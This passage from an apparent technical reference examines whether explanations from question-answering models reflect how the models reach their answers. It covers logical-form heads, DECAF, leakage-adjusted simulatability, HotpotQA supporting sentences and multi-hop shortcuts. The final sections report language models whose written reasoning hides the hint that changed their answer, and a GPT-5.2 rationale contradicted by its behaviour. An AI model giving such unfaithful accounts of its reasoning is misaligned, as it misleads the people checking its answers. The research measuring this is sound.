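The method has other limits. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recover a property that the experimenters removed from an earlier one. It can also remove too much. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues then gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. This fully restored word prediction for parts of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently destroyed other information.

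### What would support the shared-understanding reply?

An experimenter could apply the same method to the clinical network by taking the word vectors that the answer head reads and removing whatever predicts the logical form. If the answers stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the reply, at least for information that a linear probe can find. If the network began to copy out dates when doctors asked for doses, and removing random directions had no such effect, the reply would be much more plausible.

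Even that result could mislead. In the toy network, v predicts the form for 98 of 100 questions, so the procedure would remove v along with u. Answer accuracy would then collapse, although the answer head never used the question's wording. Giving back the true forms would not reveal the mistake, because a retrained answer head could use them to choose between doses and dates.

A better test would use sentences that contain both a dose and an end date, such as "Iron 325 mg, stop 12 May." The experimenter would ask for the dose, then change only the part of the internal vectors that distinguishes dosage questions from end-date questions. If this consistently changed the form to the end date and the answer to "12 May" across many sentences, both heads would very probably be using the same representation of the question. In the toy network, the form would change but the answer would still be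 "325 mg".

Rawat and colleagues report no test of this kind, so their study doesn't show whether the reply holds for their network. Even if it does, the form head can sometimes predict the wrong logical form from the shared information while the network still answers correctly.

### One generator, two prefixes

Answers and forms can be further apart still. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DECAF*, trained one text generator to produce both, for questions about Freebase, a large database of facts. The system retrieves passages of text made from the database and runs the generator on the question and the passages twice, with a different prefix each time:

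direct answer = dec(enc("Question Answering:", x))

form = dec(enc("Semantic Parsing:", x))

For the question "What video game engine did incentive software develop?", the first run should produce "Freescape", and the second should produce a query for game engines whose developer is Incentive Software. The two runs use the same weights, but the encoder produces different vectors in each, so the two outputs are not computed from the same h. Replacing the logical form can't change the direct answer.

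Sharing the weights made little difference to accuracy. On WebQSP, one of the question sets, the shared generator's top direct answer was right 74.7% of the time, and its top answer from running its predicted logical forms was right 74.3% of the time. With two separate networks, the figures were 74.2% and 72.7%. Two networks can therefore often agree without sharing weights, because both are usually right.

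An earlier experiment with prefixes suggests that explanations from a separate run can be misleading. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to give an answer under one prefix and an explanation in ordinary language under another. They trained a second model to guess the generator's answers and measured how much the explanations helped. Their score gives equal weight to explanations that give the answer away and those that don't. The explanations lowered the score by 15.8 points on the task of comparing two sentences and by 7.1 on a set of commonsense questions. The drop came from explanations that did not give the answer away. These are a minority, so the score exaggerates how often readers would go wrong.

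When the generator was given its own answer before explaining it, the explanations raised the score by 4.3 points on the sentence task, about as much as human explanations did. Providing the answer makes the explanation a better guide to what the model answered, but these explanations could not have influenced the answer either, because it came first.

Unlike these systems, DECAF executes its forms. It generates several forms and several direct answers for each question, runs the forms on Freebase, and ranks the results with a weight of λ for answers from forms and 1 − λ for direct answers. On the GrailQA questions, F1 rose from 56.5 to 78.7 when Yu and colleagues raised λ from 0.49 to 0.51, so that answers from forms began to outrank direct answers. They chose λ = 1, which means that DECAF uses the result of the first form that runs, and uses the top direct answer only if none does.

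None of the predicted logical forms ran for 11.3% of the questions in WebQSP, 15.8% in GrailQA and 30.2% in ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions are harder, so the final answers to these questions came from the direct run. Every final answer in FreebaseQA also came from the direct run, because that dataset has no logical forms for training.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was which musical composition was completed the earliest. The direct run returned a piece by David Bowie, which was wrong. The logical form ran and returned "Ce fut en mai", which was right and became the final answer. In another example, the question was about the locomotive class of British Rail's class 04. The system wrote a form that omitted the word "steam" and did not run, and the direct run supplied the correct answer, "0-6-0". If the system printed the failed form beside that answer, a reader would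 naturally assume that the answer came from the database.

Even when a form runs, the system has to show the form that produced the answer. DECAF uses the first form that runs, which may not be the one it ranked highest. An interface that always displayed the top-ranked form would sometimes show a failed query next to an answer that came from a lower-ranked one.

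## What evidence would show that an explanation tracks the computation?

Tests of an explanation differ in how much a pass or a failure proves. A test is necessary if every faithful explanation passes it, so failing it shows that an explanation is unfaithful. A test is sufficient if only faithful explanations pass it. The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are agreement with human annotation, consistency with the answer, a shared response to changes in the input, and interventions. None of these is sufficient, because an unfaithful model can pass any of them.

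### Agreement with human annotation

Matching the logical form a person wrote is neither necessary nor sufficient for a predicted form to track the computation. The toy network's form head gets all 100 forms right, but its answer head doesn't use the question. A database engine that runs a misparsed form computes its answer from that form, so the form is faithful even though it doesn't match the human-written one.

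Explanations in ordinary language have the same problem. Hase and colleagues scored their generator's explanations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written text. On the task of comparing two sentences, the explanations scored 19.5 when the generator wrote them without its own answer as input and 19.4 when it had the answer. Despite these nearly equal scores, the first set misled an observer trying to predict the generator's answers, while the second set helped.

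In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced bad explanations. Their model judged whether a sentence was true of a photograph, and a generator then explained the judgement. When they gave the generator only the label, without the photograph or the sentence, similarity to human explanations fell from 0.888 to 0.865 on BERTScore, a common measure, but much further on METEOR, from 0.245 to 0.097. Some similarity measures can therefore detect an explanation that has nothing to do with the input, but it would be unwise to rely on them for this.

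### Consistency with the answer

An answer is consistent with a logical form if the form implies that answer. An inconsistent answer refutes the form as an explanation of how the system found the answer, but may not refute it as an explanation of how the network interpreted the question. The network might correctly interpret the question as being about the dosage of iron and then copy "40 mg" from the nitroglycerin line. If the form is meant to explain only the interpretation, the necessary test is whether the answer is the right kind of value, in this case a dose and not a date.

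Consistency is not enough to establish either claim. A system could copy the first number in the note and then pick a form to suit it. When a doctor asks for the date the patient stops taking iron, this system answers "325 mg" and prints the form for the dosage. Its forms always match its answers, even though the forms play no part in choosing the answers.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most published tests of faithfulness measure only this kind of self-consistency. They point out that the pathways for the answer and the explanation "may not even share parameters". They were also the first to run the tests on the same models and data. On a sentence-comparison task, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters passed, depending on the test. Part of this spread arises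 because some tests apply to reasoning written before the answer and others to explanations written after it.

### Simulatability and leaked answers

Researchers can't execute an explanation written in ordinary language, so they test it with an observer, either a person or a second model. The observer predicts the original model's answer from the input alone, and then from the input and the explanation. The original model is simulatable to the extent that the observer predicts its answers correctly, and the improvement in accuracy when the explanation is added measures what the explanation contributes.

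An explanation can make the model's answer trivial to predict by stating it, as "She takes 325 mg" does, without revealing anything about how the model worked. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations give the answer away about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on sentence comparisons. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) use bare repetition as a benchmark, arguing that a good measure of consistency should give its highest score to an explanation that just repeats the model's answer, since nothing could be more consistent with it. They acknowledge that such an explanation reveals very little about the model's reasoning.

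The leakage-adjusted measure that Hase and colleagues propose, LAS, separates the explanations into two groups. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Within each group, they compute the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it, and then average the two results:

LAS = ½ (LAS<sub>leaking</sub> + LAS<sub>non-leaking</sub>)

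Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Explanations | Questions | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 8 | 5 | −30 points |
| All | 100 | 80 | 95 | +15 points |

The unadjusted gain is 15 points, but LAS is (20 − 30)/2 = −5 points. Shanklin and colleagues describe measures of faithfulness by the comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison and how they aggregate the results. Here the observer's predictions are the same in both calculations, and the difference in aggregation alone changes the measured effect of the explanations from helpful to harmful.

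LAS doesn't fully remove the effect of leakage. In the leaking group, the observer can get the answer from the explanation alone, so the gain of 20 points is the share of answers that the observer missed without the explanation. A generator that sees only the label can therefore score well. In the experiment by Sia and colleagues, explanations from such a generator had a LAS of 0.068, slightly higher than the 0.047 for those from a generator that also saw the photograph and the sentence.

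Scores also depend on the observer. Chan and colleagues found that telling an observer the model's answer raised the observer's accuracy on sentence comparisons by 9 points if it was a pretrained language model and by 55 points if they had trained it from scratch. The pretrained observer could already guess most of the answers, so any explanation could add little.

A better test is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different but related question, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) do in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. The observer, another language model, then predicts the judgement for a patient who differs in one or two respects. It sees the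 model's original answer whether or not it sees the explanation, so an explanation gains nothing by repeating that answer. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models would behave. However, between 5% and 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

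Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. They reasonably take the difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge. But the unrelated models had no access to the computation they were explaining, and their explanations still provided nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Simulatability is therefore not sufficient for faithfulness. A positive gain isn't necessary either, because a faithful explanation doesn't help an observer who can already predict the answer.

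### Shared response to changes in the input

If one computation produces both the answer and the explanation, changes to the input should affect them in similar ways. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) based two tests on this idea in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They trained T5-Base, a text generator with 220 million parameters, to write an answer followed by an explanation.

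The tests used E-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples of sentence comparisons, and two versions of CoS-E, a much smaller set of commonsense questions. One of these questions is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". T5 writes the answer first, so the explanation can't affect it. The tests instead check for a weaker connection, which is whether the same things in the input matter to both.

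The test of robustness equivalence adds random noise to the vectors of the input words. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance σ², which the researchers increased step by step. If the answer breaks down at one level of noise and the explanation at a very different level, the two can't be strongly connected. For answers, Wiegreffe and colleagues measured accuracy and how many answers changed. For explanations, they used this score:

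quality = accuracy from input and explanation − accuracy from input alone

Separate T5 models supplied these accuracies by predicting the correct answer, which is not always the answer that the original model gave.

On the first version of CoS-E, answer accuracy fell most steeply between σ² = 15 and σ² = 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. At 15, the model still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a sensible reason. At 20, its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on all three datasets supported the conclusion that answers and explanations are similarly robust.

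This is fairly weak evidence, because noise that stops a model from writing coherent sentences will ruin any two outputs at once. The quality score is also a rough measure. Even without noise, it was −0.9 on E-SNLI and about −6 on both versions of CoS-E, so the explanations slightly lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a low score can come from a wrong answer as well as a poor explanation.

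Their other test, feature importance agreement, is more specific. It checks whether the input words that matter to the answer also matter to the explanation. The importance of word i to the answer is

a<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> ‖∂ℓ<sub>k</sub>/∂x<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the input word's vector, ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the model's score for the k-th word of the answer, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The formula measures how much the answer's scores would change if that vector changed slightly. Summing over the words of the explanation instead gives the input word's importance to the explanation.

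The researchers masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words that mattered most to either the answer or the explanation, retrained T5 on the masked data, and compared the results with those from masking random words. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered to the answer. Masking the words that mattered to the answer also made the explanations worse than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

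Wiegreffe and colleagues call the tests a sanity check and write that the tests "address only necessary and not sufficient properties". Parcalabescu and Frank think that even a passing result is hard to interpret, because the study sets only loose thresholds for how similar the two responses must be. Sia and colleagues object that if a generator fits its explanation to the model's answer, anything that changes the answer will also change the explanation, whether or not the explanation is true.

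Later results were less encouraging. Parcalabescu and Frank measured each word's contribution by leaving out different combinations of words, then compared the words' contributions to the answer with their contributions to the explanation. Their score, CC-SHAP, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the contributions are in the same proportions. On sentence comparisons, 11 models averaged between −0.11 and 0.18 for explanations written after the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank prompted these models without training them to explain the task, so the scores don't contradict the T5 results, but they suggest that agreement can't be assumed.

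Logical forms need a modified version of these tests, because the correct form depends only on the question, while the answer also depends on the note. The words "325 mg" in the note should matter greatly to the answer and not at all to the form, and noise in the note should damage the answer more than the form. A faithful form could therefore fail a comparison that covers the whole input, and it needs to pass only on the words of the question.

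Passing this test still isn't sufficient. Suppose a form head has learned that questions about iron are nearly always about dosage, and an answer head uses the word "iron" to find the right line and then copies the first number. Both outputs depend mainly on the word "iron", so the network passes. But the answer head never used the distinction between a dosage and an end date, which is what the form expresses.

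Sia and colleagues propose changing the input in a way that follows from the explanation. If a model rejects a sentence about a dog and the explanation is that the animal is a cat, not a dog, the model should accept the sentence once "cat" replaces "dog". For a logical form, an experimenter could change "dose" to "stop date" in the question and check that both the form and the answer change. This test would expose the network that relies on "iron", but not one whose two heads detect the word "dose" separately.

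### Interventions

An experimenter can also edit the predicted logical form and see whether the answer changes. This test is needed to support the claim that the answer follows from the form. It isn't needed for the more modest claim that the form shows how the network interpreted the question, because the form can show this accurately without affecting the answer.

Passing this test shows that the model can use the logical form, but not that it normally does. For example, a model might copy the first dose it finds when the form fits the question, and follow the form only when an experimenter has made the form and the question conflict.

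Editing the network's internal vectors, or removing information from them as in amnesic probing, provides the most direct evidence about parallel heads. These experiments depend on how researchers decide which part of a vector represents, say, "dosage". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any function can map between the steps of an algorithm and a network's vectors, then under mild conditions any algorithm fits any network perfectly. In its experiments, interventions had almost exactly the effects an algorithm predicted, even in untrained networks with random weights. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this problem, but a linear mapping can miss information stored nonlinearly. A successful internal intervention is therefore strong evidence only if the mapping is simple and the result holds on new examples.

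### A test battery for parallel heads

This reference proposes the following tests of its own for networks like the one Rawat and colleagues built. The logical form can't cause the answer in these networks, so the tests check only whether the form shows how the network interpreted the question when it answered.

The central test uses questions for which the network predicts the wrong logical form. On these questions, an answer head that shares the form head's reading of the question should give a different answer from one that ignores it, whereas both would tend to answer correctly if the form were right. For example, if a doctor asks for the end date and the network predicts the form for the dosage, the experimenter checks whether the answer is a date, which fits the true form, or a dose, which fits the predicted one.

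The sentence must contain both values, as in "Iron 325 mg, stop 12 May," so that the network has to select one. The two forms must also have different answers, which excludes nearly equivalent pairs.

Suppose an experimenter asks two networks the same 100 questions about doses and end dates, and each network predicts the correct logical form for 80 of them.

| Predicted form | Answer | Network A | Network B |
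|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Fits the form | 74 | 74 |
| Right | Gives the other value | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Gives neither value | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Fits the true form | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong | Fits the predicted form | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong | Gives neither value | 2 | 2 |

Networks A and B predict equally accurate forms, but A answers 74 + 15 = 89 questions correctly and B answers 74 + 3 = 77, so A does better on the usual scores. However, A's answers fit its predicted forms only 77 times, against 89 times for B. When A's form is wrong, its answer usually fits the doctor's actual question, so the form is a poor guide to how A interpreted the question.

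Some answers will fit a wrong form by accident. When the form is right, both networks give the other value 4 times out of 80, or 5% of the time. At that rate, we would expect about one of the 20 answers given with wrong forms to fit the predicted form. Three or more would fit in about one in 13 such experiments, so A's count may well be due to chance, but B's count of 15 cannot be.

### When both heads misread the question

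Two explanations could still account for B's 15 matches out of 20. For example, the question "How much longer should she take iron?" asks for an end date, but in the training data "how much" usually introduces a question about dosage. The encoder may represent the question as one about dosage, and both heads may use that representation. In that case the form accurately shows the misinterpretation behind the answer. Alternatively, each head may have learned its own response to "how much", the form head from the physician's labels and the answer head from the answers. The heads then make the same mistake because the question is misleading, and the form doesn't show anything that the answer head used.

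A second network, trained separately to predict forms, can help to distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter compares the second network's wrong forms with B's answers. Suppose the second network also gets 20 forms wrong. If B's answers fit 14 of them, misleading questions would account for most of the pattern, and B's own forms would reveal little about B in particular. If B's answers fit only 4, B's own forms would be much more informative. Mayne and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared a model's explanations with those from unrelated models.

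The experimenter can also keep the question's wording fixed and change the note. The form head in the clinical network takes a summary of the question and note together as input, so it may predict different forms for the same question when the note changes. If the answers change along with the forms, the wording can't be the whole cause, though something in the notes might still cause errors in each head separately.

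If a network passes these tests, it is worth trying the internal intervention proposed earlier for sentences with two values. The experimenter should find a linear direction that separates dosage questions from end-date questions, test it on new sentences, and compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size. A pass would support the modest claim only for doses and end dates. To test the forms with "causes" and "given", the experimenter would have to start again with notes such as the one about prednisone, asthma and high blood sugar.

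## Where have explanations in question answering come apart from the answers?

The head most similar to the logical-form head is one that picks out the sentences supporting an answer. Researchers have built many systems with this kind of head for the *HotpotQA* dataset (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers read two related Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question meant to need both, and marked the sentences they used to answer it. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. One paragraph says the singer Andrew Wood died days before the release, and the other says he had sung in Malfunkshun, which is the answer. In the standard test, the system receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight others.

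Yang and colleagues built a system with one output for the answer and another that classifies each sentence as supporting the answer or not. The two outputs share their lower layers and are trained together, much like the heads of the clinical network. Training the system to pick supporting sentences raised the F1 of its answers from 56.19 to 58.28, a gain similar to the one from logical forms.

Unlike Rawat and colleagues, Yang and colleagues report how often both outputs were right. The answer was exactly right for 44.44% of the questions, but the answer and the set of sentences were both exactly right for only 11.56%, so about three quarters of the right answers came with a wrong set of sentences. Some of these errors are harmless, because people also disagree about which sentences an answer needs. One crowd worker's responses matched those of others on both parts only 52.30% of the time.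 Like the scores for logical forms, the joint score relies on separate answer keys, so it doesn't measure whether the sentences support the answer the system gave.

### Sentences used but not shown, and shown but not used

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, read through the outputs of this system and of an improved version that Qi and colleagues published in 2019. They found two kinds of mismatch. "Silent facts" are sentences the system used but did not show, and "unused facts" are sentences it showed that had nothing to do with its answer.

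Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and shows only sentences about Mother Love Bone. These sentences are relevant, and the crowd workers marked some of them too, but none mentions Malfunkshun, so a reader can't tell where the answer came from. In a real example from Schuff and colleagues, the system answered correctly and showed one relevant sentence and one irrelevant one, but left out the sentence that contained the answer. It scored 1 out of 1 for the answer and 0.5 for the explanation, although the explanation was useless for checking the answer.

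The usual scores can also penalize a good explanation. If a system gives a wrong answer and shows the sentence that caused the error, the answer and the explanation both score zero, even though the reader can see what went wrong. The same applies when a database engine returns a wrong answer because it ran a misparsed logical form.

### Two scores for the mismatch

To measure how well explanations fit answers, Schuff and colleagues propose two scores that need no human annotation. The answer-location score, LocA, depends on whether the answer lies inside the sentences shown:

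LocA = I / (A + O)

Here A is the total number of answers, I is the number inside the sentences shown, and O is the number outside them. For the 2019 baseline system, 67.48% of the answers were inside and 11.55% were outside, so LocA was 67.48 / (100 + 11.55), or 60.49%. The remaining answers were in neither group, for example because they came from an article's title.

About one answer in nine came from a sentence that the system had not offered as support, so the sentences shown were not the source of those answers. A high LocA, like other kinds of consistency, isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful, because a system could get every answer inside the explanation just by showing the whole text.

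The fact-removal score, FARM, comes from an intervention on the input. The experimenters delete up to k of the sentences that the system selected, most relevant first, and record the share of answers that change, c<sub>rel</sub>(k). They then do the same with sentences that the system did not select, which gives c<sub>irr</sub>(k). The score combines the two:

FARM(k) = c<sub>rel</sub>(k) / (1 + c<sub>irr</sub>(k))

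With k = 4, deleting selected sentences changed 77.06% of the baseline's answers, and deleting unselected sentences changed 16.39%. Its FARM score was therefore 0.7706 / 1.1639, or 66.20%.

The two shares are more informative than the combined score. If every deletion of either kind changed the answer, the selected sentences would matter no more than the others, but FARM would still be 50%. The first share is also partly guaranteed, because a system that copies its answer from the text usually has to change it when the sentence containing it is deleted, however it chose that answer. The second share is better evidence because it shows directly that sentences outside the explanation affected the answer.

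### Discarding the unselected sentences

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of tying the answer to the explanation. The first, a network called Select & Forget, picks the relevant sentences, replaces the vectors of all other sentences with zeros, and then predicts the answer.

The second keeps the baseline's design and adds a penalty to its training:

J = p<sub>a</sub>(1 − p<sub>e</sub>)c<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)p<sub>e</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)(1 − p<sub>e</sub>)c<sub>3</sub>

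Here p<sub>a</sub> is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and p<sub>e</sub> is the probability it gives to the sentences people marked. The constant c<sub>1</sub> is the penalty for a right answer with the wrong sentences, c<sub>2</sub> for a wrong answer with the right sentences, and c<sub>3</sub> for getting both wrong.

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Baseline | Select & Forget | Baseline with penalty | Select & Forget with penalty |
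|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of answers | 63.76 | 59.99 | 63.56 | 60.60 |
| Precision of sentences shown | 78.01 | 78.84 | 66.79 | 70.09 |
| Recall of sentences shown | 85.26 | 85.45 | 93.26 | 92.03 |
| Answers outside the sentences shown | 11.55 | 1.53 | 6.89 | 1.01 |
| Answers changed by deleting selected sentences | 77.06 | 86.05 | 81.69 | 84.58 |
| Answers changed by deleting unselected sentences | 16.39 | 13.91 | 11.41 | 10.36 |
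| LocA | 60.49 | 70.60 | 67.92 | 75.56 |
| FARM(4) | 66.20 | 75.54 | 73.32 | 76.64 |

Select & Forget cut the share of answers outside the explanation from 11.55% to 1.53%, but the F1 of its answers fell by almost four points, partly because mistakes in selecting sentences now carry over to the answers. The network got 50.4% of answers exactly right when it selected all the sentences that people had marked, compared with 20.6% when it selected none of them.

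The penalty barely affected the answers, but its benefits are harder to interpret. Judging from its higher recall and lower precision, the network with the penalty showed more sentences, and a longer explanation is more likely to contain the answer by chance. The penalty also doesn't compare the explanation with the network's answer. In the best version of the baseline with the penalty, c<sub>2</sub> was 2.02 and c<sub>3</sub> was 3.10. Therefore, even when the network answered wrongly, training favoured sentences that support the right answer over sentences that might have explained the wrong answer.

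### Does discarding sentences guarantee faithfulness?

Select & Forget can still use information from sentences it has discarded. It reads the whole text before discarding anything, and its self-attention layers let the vector for each word take in information from all the other words. Setting a sentence's vectors to zero doesn't remove information that has already reached the vectors of other sentences. In the note about iron and nitroglycerin, for example, the vector for "325" might already reflect that another line has a smaller dose. The network could use this after discarding the nitroglycerin line, and the doctor would see only the line about iron.

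The deletion experiment suggests that this happens in practice. Deleting up to four unselected sentences changed 13.91% of Select & Forget's answers, not much less than the baseline's 16.39%. The deleted sentences may have influenced the vectors of the sentences that the network kept, or deleting them may have led the network to select different sentences. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, but in both cases the answer depended on text that the explanation left out.

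Even 1.53% of answers coming from outside the explanation is surprising, because the network is supposed to discard everything else. Presumably it can still select positions in the discarded sentences after their vectors are set to zero.

A stricter design would pass only the selected sentences, as plain text, to a second network that has never read the rest. The discarded sentences could then affect the answer only by influencing which sentences are selected. The selection can still convey a lot of information, as in the earlier thought experiment where a selector signals its decision by how many words it passes on. The design would therefore show which text the answer came from, but not why the first network selected that text.

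### Did better-matched explanations help people?

Schuff and colleagues asked 40 people to judge whether answers were right. Each person saw 25 questions with answers and explanations from one of four sources: the baseline, the baseline with the penalty, Select & Forget, or the human annotations.

People who used Select & Forget accepted wrong answers 9.25% less often than people who used the baseline, and people who used the baseline with the penalty did so 6.43% less often (these are probably percentage points). This is the most important result for medicine, where believing a wrong answer can harm a patient. People's judgements were also right more often overall, by 9.17% with Select & Forget and 10.79% with the penalty.

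People may have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because they were more suspicious of answers in general. On average, they underestimated the accuracy of Select & Forget by 6.40% and overestimated the baseline's by 2.93%. But suspicion alone can't explain the fall, because it would also have led people to reject more right answers, and their judgements improved overall.

The study was small, with only ten people using each source if the researchers divided the participants evenly. The researchers report no significance tests. The systems also gave different answers to some of the questions, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than another's.

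The researchers also checked which scores predicted how well people did. HotpotQA ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the scores for answers and supporting sentences. The baseline had the highest joint F1 of the three systems, but its users judged answers the least accurately. Two other scores, FARM(4) and LocA, ranked the systems in the same order as how well their users avoided accepting wrong answers. However, three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would agree one time in six.

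The user study suggests that scoring answers and explanations separately can favour a system whose mistakes are harder to catch. Users' better judgements don't show that the explanations were faithful.

### Questions that don't need every step

An explanation may also include steps that the system didn't need to take. HotpotQA's supporting sentences are meant to form a chain, in which the reader finds Andrew Wood in one paragraph and then Wood's former band in the other. If a system can find the answer without the first step, it may show both sentences without having used both.

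*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested whether answering multi-hop questions requires combining paragraphs, using a network that can't combine them. The network reads each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer from each, and returns the answer from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain one. It scored 67.08 F1, close to the 69.76 of the best leaderboard system at the time.

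One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. A system is meant to use one paragraph to identify the animal as the bonobo and another to find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the former name there without using any information about the reserve.

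A logical form for this question might be:

`formerName(animalProtectedBy(Lomako Yokokala))`

The logical form correctly states the question. But if a network just looked for the former name of any animal, it carried out only the outer part of the form, and a reader would wrongly believe that it had carried out the rest.

People can use the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1, while others who did not see one of the two necessary paragraphs still scored 82.06.

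The researchers then examined 100 of these questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough:

| What the question needs | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because no other paragraph offers a plausible answer | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |
| Unclear, because the marked answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

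Yang and colleagues had earlier sampled 100 questions of all kinds and judged that only about 6% could be answered from a single paragraph. Their result probably differs from Min and colleagues' because Min and colleagues also considered which wrong answers the other eight paragraphs made available. Whether a question needs two steps depends on the accompanying text as well as its wording, so a logical form, which depends only on the question, can't show that a particular text offers a shortcut.

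In another experiment, Min and colleagues cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word, so the bonobo question would become roughly "What is the former name". The network's F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13. A head that predicts logical forms could have produced a detailed, correct form from the whole question, while the answer head needed little more than the first few words.

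Min and colleagues replaced the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones chosen to mislead their network, and its F1 dropped to 46.84. After training on similar paragraphs, the network recovered to 60.10, even though it still combined no information across paragraphs. But it did little better than chance on comparisons that clearly require two facts, such as which of two writers was born first.

### Finding the facts without connecting them

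A network that can't connect paragraphs shows that shortcuts exist, but other systems may not use them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of a given system's score could come from "disconnected reasoning", in which the system never uses one necessary fact to select or interpret another.

In one example, the question is about a country that became independent in the year the cold war began. A good reader finds that the cold war began in 1947, then looks for a country that became independent that year. A system could instead get the answer, India, from the only sentence about a country's independence, and separately pick the only sentence about the cold war. Its explanation would then contain exactly the right two sentences, although the system had not connected them.

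To detect this, Trivedi and colleagues ask each question twice. If the necessary facts are f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>, the system first sees the text without f<sub>1</sub> and then the text without f<sub>2</sub>. They take the answer in which the system has more confidence:

answer = a<sub>1</sub> if s(a<sub>1</sub>) > s(a<sub>2</sub>), otherwise a<sub>2</sub>

Here a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the two answers and s is the system's confidence score. If the chosen answer is right, the system could have answered without connecting the facts, because it never saw them together. For supporting facts, the researchers merge the two sets of sentences the system picked.

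When the test was applied to XLNet, then a recent large language model, only 17.5 points of its 71.9 answer F1 required connecting both facts, about the same as for a much simpler network. XLNet scored higher overall, but nearly all of its advantage came from questions it could answer without connecting the facts.

The test may overestimate how often XLNet used the shortcut, because a system might connect two facts when it sees both and still guess correctly when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a system may also behave differently on incomplete text. So the 17.5 points are best read as the part of the score that the shortcut can't explain.

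Their result for supporting sentences is more worrying for explanations. When they trained XLNet on the incomplete texts, the merged sets of sentences scored 75.7 F1, higher than the original HotpotQA system's 66.66 on the complete text. An explanation can therefore match the human annotation well even when the system never saw the necessary facts together.

Trivedi and colleagues made the shortcut harder to use by asking systems to recognise when a text lacked a necessary fact. A system gets credit for a question only if it correctly identifies one complete text and two incomplete ones. With this requirement, the answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

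The same idea would work for logical forms with more than one condition. Suppose a doctor asks "What dose of iron was she taking when the infection began?" and the note gives the date of the infection and two doses with different dates. If an experimenter deletes the date of the infection, the network should no longer be able to choose between the doses. If it still confidently gives the same answer, the part of the logical form about the infection probably played no role in producing it.

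### Written reasons that leave out a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A common test is to add a hint to the question and see whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models correctly answered 1 to a number-sequence problem but switched to 0 when a hint suggested it. Most of them justified 0 without mentioning the hint.

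Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review earlier results in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put the correct option in the same position in every multiple-choice example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

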